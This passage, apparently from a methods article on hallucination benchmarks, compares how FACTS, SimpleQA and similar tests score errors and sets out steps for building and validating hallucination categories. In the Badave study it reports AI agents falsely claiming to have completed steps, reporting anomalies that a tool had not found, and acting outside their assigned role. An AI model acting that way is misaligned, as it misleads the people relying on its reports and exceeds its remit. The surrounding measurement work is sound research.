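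The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is somewhat more than half. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next with 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

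This rate differs from the one in HalluLens, which is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong. At launch, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% on AA-Omniscience, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. If we ignore partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's attempts were wrong and about 58% of Haiku's, so the two would be nearly equal on HalluLens's measure even though Haiku declined far more often.

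Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in the company's overall index of model ability, giving accuracy twice as much weight.

### How the divisions map onto factuality and faithfulness

| Division | Closest survey category | What the mapping loses |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | Factuality | Whether a model that failed was wrong or declined |
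| FACTS Search | Factuality | Whether the model found the right page |
| FACTS Grounding | Faithfulness | Failures for being too vague |
| FACTS Multimodal | Both | Failures for leaving out essential facts |
| Incorrect | Factuality | Little, for short questions |
| Not attempted | None | The whole grade |

The last row loses the most, because surveys of hallucination classify faulty output, and "I don't know" contains no false or unfaithful statement to classify. The closest match is under-informative answers, which Zhang and colleagues keep separate from hallucination. A benchmark has to score every response, including "I don't know".

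The FACTS Score also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, even though Parametric and Search use SimpleQA's grades, which do. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both got about 16% of the Parametric questions right. But GPT-5 mini declined 68% and got about 16% wrong, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14% and got about 70% wrong. Only the detailed results show that Grok 4 Fast is more likely to mislead a user.

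Grounding fits faithfulness well, except that it also requires a reply to answer the user's question. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges", the reply may be faithful to the document, but it still fails. Without this rule, a model could get a high score by saying very little.

Multimodal is the hardest to classify. In one example, a model describes a mural well but gets the color and position of the artist's signature wrong, so the answer is unfaithful to the image. In another, it assigns a butterfly to the wrong genus, which may be due to a gap in its knowledge or a misreading of the picture. The test marks both answers as containing a contradiction. It also fails answers that omit essential facts, even if everything in them is true.

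### Unnecessary categories, or old ones renamed?

These benchmarks may omit the survey categories because their designers found them unnecessary. This seems true of SimpleQA and its successors. Their questions have one short answer each, so almost every hallucination is a wrong fact, and a taxonomy has little to sort. But that is only because the tests are narrow. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that short answers may not predict how factual a model's long answers are, and self-contradiction and unverifiable claims are more of a problem in long answers.

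FACTS avoids the categories differently, by fixing the source of information before the model answers. Grounding tests only whether the document supports the statement. This is an advantage over the surveys' schemes, which can force a choice between two labels that both fit, as with the summary that reversed the Nile.

The other reading is that the benchmark designers rebuilt the surveys' distinction under new names. The best evidence for this is the split between Grounding and Parametric. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues begin by dividing factuality research into work on factuality "with respect to a given context" and "with respect to general world knowledge". Huang and colleagues had separated faithfulness to the user's material from factuality in much the same way two years earlier.

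The resemblance between FACTS and that survey is at least as likely to come from a shared background in older work on summaries and question answering as from borrowing. The FACTS leaderboard paper cites earlier evaluations for each half of the division, including FELM and TruthfulQA for world knowledge. Google had also used the vocabulary before. Its paper on the first version of FACTS Grounding dates from January 2025, and SimpleQA Verified separated grounding from "parametric factuality" that September. Lukas Haas co-wrote both of those papers and the one on the leaderboard.

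The second reading therefore holds for half of FACTS, as long as "rebuilt" doesn't mean "copied". It doesn't hold for Search, where a wrong answer could come from a failed search, a misread page or the model's memory. It also doesn't hold for the not-attempted grade, which has no equivalent among the survey categories.

The new names can mislead readers because "factuality" now covers both sides of the old distinction. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, lists SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding together under "Factuality". FACTS Grounding checks answers against a supplied document, so a model that accurately repeats a mistake in the document passes. Someone who knows "factuality" from Huang and colleagues would expect both tests to check answers against the world.

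## How to choose and test categories for a new benchmark

Designers of a new hallucination benchmark can adopt a survey's categories or build their own from errors they have observed. Adopting a survey's categories makes results easier to compare, but the surveys' definitions leave gaps that each benchmark has to fill. Categories built from observed errors fit the test better, though other researchers may never use them. Most designers would probably do best to take broad categories from a survey and finer ones from a pilot study.

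Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, seem to have done this with one model's answers to 4,000 Arabic questions. They report organizing the errors they observed into five broad types and 22 finer ones. Four of the broad types share their names with subtypes in Huang and colleagues' survey.

A taxonomy's popularity is not a good reason to adopt it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that wide use of a benchmark or metric does not make it valid, and the same is true of taxonomies.

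### 1. Name the reference for truth

Designers first have to decide whether an output must agree with the supplied text, the model's own output, or the world. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, found 333 papers that defined "hallucination" but no consistent definition among them, so readers can't infer from the word alone which of the three a benchmark checks against.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Bean and colleagues recommend writing a precise definition that acknowledges what the test leaves out and, if the concept has several components, measuring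 each one separately.

A survey's scheme is a good choice when it checks output against the same reference as the task. Huang and colleagues' context inconsistency category could suit summaries, and their factuality branch could suit questions asked without a document. If a supplied document might contradict well-known facts, Bang and colleagues advise deciding whether following the document or being factually correct matters more in the intended use.

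Some tasks need a reference that the surveys did not cover. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) studied 225 records of AI agents working on industrial maintenance problems. In one, the agents had to look for anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but the final answer reported anomalies. Badave and colleagues count this as both a factual and a procedural hallucination. Their procedural category covers steps that an agent skips or falsely claims to have completed, so the agent's steps are checked against the required workflow. For tasks like these, it makes sense to build categories from observed errors.

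### 2. Decide whether categories may overlap

An answer can need two labels because it contains two errors. In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) give the example of a summary sentence that names the winner of a book prize as Jeffrey Silberman and describes the prize as one for the best book in English. One annotator called the sentence intrinsic because of the claim about English. The other called it extrinsic because the article did not give Silberman's first name. The annotators had noticed different problems, so their labels don't show whether they disagreed about the categories.

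Labelling each faulty passage separately solves this problem. Bekhouche and colleagues did this and found more than one error in 22% of the hallucinated answers.

A single error can fit two categories. For example, a summary that reverses the course of the Nile contradicts both the document and the facts. For such errors, designers can either allow several labels or write a rule for which label takes precedence. *HalluScore* (2026), another Arabic benchmark, avoids the choice by giving every answer one label for factuality and another for faithfulness. Badave and colleagues allowed several types per record, and 48.7% of the hallucinated records had more than one, which a single label would have hidden.

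A benchmark can adopt the surveys' schemes unchanged only if it allows several labels per error, because the schemes contain no rule for choosing between categories when an error fits more than one. If each error must have one label, designers should collect the overlapping cases from a pilot and write a rule for labeling them.

### 3. Write a rule for true but unsupported claims

Suppose a test asks who wrote *Hamlet*, the reference answer is "Shakespeare", and a model answers "Shakespeare, in about 1600". The date is reasonable but is not in the reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for such answers. Reference faithfulness counts anything the reference does not support as a hallucination. Factual correctness counts an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific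 false claim. The rules agree on wrong answers and on right answers with an added false detail, but disagree on right answers with an added true detail.

To find out how much this matters, they had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the kappa between the two was 0.81. Seven language models then judged the same answers under each rule. On the 300 answers that Mistral-7B had written, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.02 under reference faithfulness and 0.62 under factual correctness. The number of answers it wrongly flagged fell from 144 to 40.

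The effect varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed on those answers (0.69 to 0.71), and a small model, Llama-3-8B, did worse under the second rule because it began to miss hallucinations. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, Valjakka and colleagues also varied the prompt structure and found that the rule itself accounted for the improvement.

The human annotators were also following the factual correctness rule, so these results don't show that it is the better rule. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. But a benchmark that doesn't state its rule may get very different labels from different judges.

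Designers can also give true additions a separate category. Ramprasad and colleagues divided extrinsic errors into false, true, and formerly true ones. This keeps more information but may make annotation harder. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries, has two classes, "benign" and "questionable", between consistent summaries and unwanted hallucinations. Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for the two clear-cut classes. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third class.

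A benchmark also needs a rule for labelling hedged answers. In a survey of 24 researchers for *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 23 thought that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition in hallucination detection, treated a wrong answer as an ordinary error if the model had expressed doubt. Two annotators reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 on answers from 17 models, but they also had verified answers and evidence to check against, so the rule probably explains only part of their agreement.

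The surveys are least useful at this step because they leave unclear whether true additions count as hallucinations. Even designers who adopt a survey's categories will have to write this rule themselves.

### 4. Pilot the labels

A pilot can be fairly small, perhaps 100 to 200 faulty outputs. These should come from several models, since one model's errors may be unusual. Two annotators should label the outputs independently, choosing from the full list of categories plus "other". They should not see a proposed label, because approving a label is easier than choosing one.

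Real errors are better than invented ones for this purpose. According to Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, an earlier benchmark, BUMP, used only errors written by people because its designers found that models' deliberate errors were systematically different. Gharsallah and colleagues got better results with a language model. When two evaluators compared its altered answers with an expert's, they rated 85% of the pairs as equally good. However, the test covered only 20 questions, and the evaluators judged how serious the errors were, not whether models make such errors naturally.

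The pilot is also the best time to choose between a survey's scheme and a new one. If few errors end up under "other" and the annotators mostly agree, the survey's categories are good enough. If many errors end up there, they can be the basis for new categories. Rare categories may have to be merged or dropped. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of summarization, took seven error types from FRANK and merged the three rarest into one. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined several existing taxonomies and dropped errors in the links between sentences, which were uncommon.

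More categories are not always more informative. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, tested this with types of question rather than types of hallucination. They sorted questions by complexity, type of answer and wording, using two, four or eight categories for each, and measured how much one system's average score varied between categories. For complexity, the standard deviation kept rising, from 0.007 with two categories to 0.053 with eight, but for type of answer and wording it peaked at four. Some of this variation must be chance, because the averages for the finest categories came from as few as 38 questions.

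People also found the eight categories hard to apply. Two annotators agreed 28.6% of the time, counting matches on the broader parent category as agreement. Fensore and colleagues compare this with 12.5% for random choice. But if each parent covers two of the eight categories, random choices would match about 25% of the time, and the annotators would have done little better than chance.

### 5. Measure agreement by category

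Suppose that two annotators sort 100 faulty answers into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations:

| | Second annotator: factuality | Second annotator: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: factuality | 50 | 15 |
| First annotator: faithfulness | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 70 answers, or 70%. But each of them chose factuality for 65 answers and faithfulness for 35, so they would often have agreed even by choosing at random in those proportions:

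chance agreement = 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

The annotators therefore achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance agreement. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024) describes a similar value, 0.373, as "fair" agreement. *HalluVerse25* (2025) uses "substantial" for values from 0.60 to 0.80. Publishing separate scores for the two categories would be risky with a kappa of 0.34. The disagreement is not visible in the totals, because both annotators report 65 factuality errors and 35 faithfulness errors.

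Agreement can also differ between categories. When one annotator chose factuality, the other agreed in 50 of 65 cases (77%). When one chose faithfulness, the other agreed in only 20 of 35 (57%), so the faithfulness definition is the one to rewrite first.

Several studies have measured agreement on types of hallucination, though their designs differ a lot:

- Ramprasad and colleagues hired two experts each for news, legal bills and medical articles. The experts first marked unsupported sentences in machine-written summaries and then classified the errors.
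- Bekhouche and colleagues had two trained assistants review labels that subject experts had already assigned.
- Badave and colleagues compared a human reviewer's labels with a language model's. The reviewer did not see the model's labels.
- *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) and *HalluVerse25* had two native speakers per language compare an original text with a version that contained a deliberate error. The annotators did not see the intended label.
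- *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) used three annotators and measured agreement on 10% of the labelled items.

| Study | Kappa for presence | Kappa for type |
|---|---|---|
| Ramprasad and colleagues, news | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ramprasad and colleagues, legal bills | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ramprasad and colleagues, medicine | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.86 for broad types, 0.80 for fine types |
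| Badave and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.66, depending on the type |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | 0.74 to 0.83, presence and type together | |
| *HalluVerse25* | 0.72 to 0.81, presence and type together | |
| *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Not measured | 0.78 and 0.88, in two datasets |

In studies that measured both, people usually agreed less on the type of hallucination than on whether there was one. In *HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark with 12 hallucination types for models that also process images, the three annotators usually agreed that a passage was hallucinated but sometimes differed on the type.

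The highest agreement figures come from the easier tasks. Bekhouche and colleagues' assistants checked existing labels, and the annotators for the two Halluverse datasets could find each error by comparing two texts. Ramprasad and colleagues' design is closest to what a benchmark of real outputs requires, and even for news its kappa for error type was only 0.45.

The medical figures are very low because errors were rare. The experts agreed on 92% of the categories, but they would have agreed nearly as often by chance. The same happened in Badave and colleagues' data with referential hallucinations, where an agent refers to something that never occurred. The reviewer and the model agreed on 204 of 225 records, or 91%, mostly because neither had used the label. Both applied it to only three records, and kappa was 0.18. It is therefore best to publish kappa, the raw agreement and the number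 of cases in each category.

An average kappa over all categories can hide low agreement in one of them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports kappas of 0.88 for invented sums of money, 0.66 for whether figures matched the source, and 0.45 for implicit claims, each based on 200 judgments. The paper therefore treats its rates for the first two categories as reliable and is more cautious about those for implicit claims.

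If a language model will label the full benchmark, designers should also test its labels against human ones. Gharsallah and colleagues suggest also writing versions of a correct answer with more and more errors and checking whether the automatic score falls each time. In their experiments, a method that split answers into separate claims did better on this check than asking a model for an overall judgment.

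Designers need not abandon a survey's scheme just because annotators' agreement is low. They can first clarify the definitions, add examples and run a second pilot. If agreement doesn't rise, they should merge the confused categories or draw the boundary where annotators can see a difference.

### 6. Set a minimum number of items for each category

Suppose a model gives faulty answers to 12 of the 60 items in a category, an error rate of 20%. If the items are a random sample of the questions that could have been asked, the standard error is:

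√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.052

If a model gets about 20% of 60 items wrong, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly twice that on either side, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. If two models with error rates near 20% each answered a different set of 60 items, their scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference is usually enough when both models answer the same items, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

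| Items in the category | Standard error for a 20% error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points |
| 38 | 6.5 points |
| 60 | 5.2 points |
| 240 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many items. The first row of the table matches the 20 items that *HAD* sampled for each combination of task and hallucination type, before filtering and editing. The second row matches the size of Fensore and colleagues' smallest category. Sixty items seem a reasonable minimum for finding large weaknesses, but a few hundred are needed to rank models with similar scores.

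Few designers do this calculation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. They recommend that designers also justify the sample size.

Filling a rare category with natural errors takes many answers. Logical inconsistencies made up 1.1% of the errors in HalluTruthQA-4K. At that rate, collecting 60 of them would take about 5,500 errors, or roughly 9,000 answers. Designers who adopt a survey's scheme may end up with several rare categories, because surveys are meant to cover everything. They can write questions that provoke the rare error, merge the category with another, or report it only as a count. Categories built from observed errors have this problem less often, since people tend to name the errors they see most.

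### 7. Release the labels and report scores by category

The released data should include the category of every item, and ideally each annotator's original labels. Other researchers can then recount the items in each category, test a different way of merging categories, or calculate a new model's score for each one. Designers who adopted a survey's scheme should say which version they used and what they changed. Those who built their own can help readers by listing the survey category closest to each of theirs.

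Separate scores are useful only if models differ in more than their overall error rate, as they seem to in Badave and colleagues' data. Five of their six models had 41 or 42 records each, from the same set of tasks. Across these five, the number of records with procedural hallucinations ranged only from 16 to 20, while the number with scope hallucinations, in which an agent acts outside its assigned role, ranged from 2 to 18. A difference as large as the latter is unlikely to be due to chance, although smaller differences in the data could be.

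Detection tools also vary in which types of error they catch well. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) compared automatic checkers on FRANK's categories. The checker that was best at finding unverifiable content did poorly on the other two kinds of error. Liu and colleagues' comparison of six models as judges, described earlier, suggests the same.

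Some evidence suggests that types of hallucination also respond differently to remedies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* divides confident errors by whether rewording the question, or a similar change that adds no information, ever produces the right answer. Existing methods for reducing hallucination worked much better on errors that such changes could correct. This division is based on models' observed behaviour and matches no survey category, so the most useful categories for choosing a remedy may not be the ones in the surveys.

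Before breaking scores down by category, designers should check that the benchmark distinguishes between models. Bang and colleagues want scores to differ more between models than between repeated runs of one model. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested 58 models with a scheme that includes ten hallucination subtypes. Differences between models accounted for only 0.41% of the variance in scores, while differences between items accounted for 74.5%. The reliability of the models' ranking was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking such scores down into ten subtypes would leave even less evidence for each.

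### Signs that the categories have gone wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One category holds most of the items | The overall score is almost the same as the score for that category | Factual contradictions make up 92.6% of the science errors in HalluTruthQA-4K; HaluEval's counts are similarly skewed |
| The domain fixes the type | In a table of types by domain, some domains have only one type | FELM's errors in mathematics and reasoning |
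| The release lacks the labels | The data files have no field for the category, so nobody can check the published counts | HaluEval; the main fields listed for HalluTruthQA-4K also include no type |
| Annotators confuse two categories | Many items have one of the two labels from one annotator and the other label from the second | The 30 split answers in the kappa example |

One category can reasonably dominate a benchmark if models make that error most often. Bekhouche and colleagues found a different mix of errors in each subject. Context inconsistency made up 61% of the errors about Islamic knowledge, where answers often cited the wrong verse or source. The overall score can keep the natural mix if the benchmark also reports an average that weights each category equally.

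When the domain determines the hallucination type, a score by type only repeats the score by domain. Annotators should therefore choose the type separately for each example in every domain. If they always choose the same type within a domain, the type label adds no information there, and the designers can leave it out.

Detectors can also confuse categories. The one in *HAD* often mixed up factual recall errors with factual inference errors, and contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output. These mistakes show which pairs to test in a pilot, though they don't prove that people would confuse the same categories. If annotators also confuse a pair, and models' scores on the two categories rise and fall together, merging them loses very little information.
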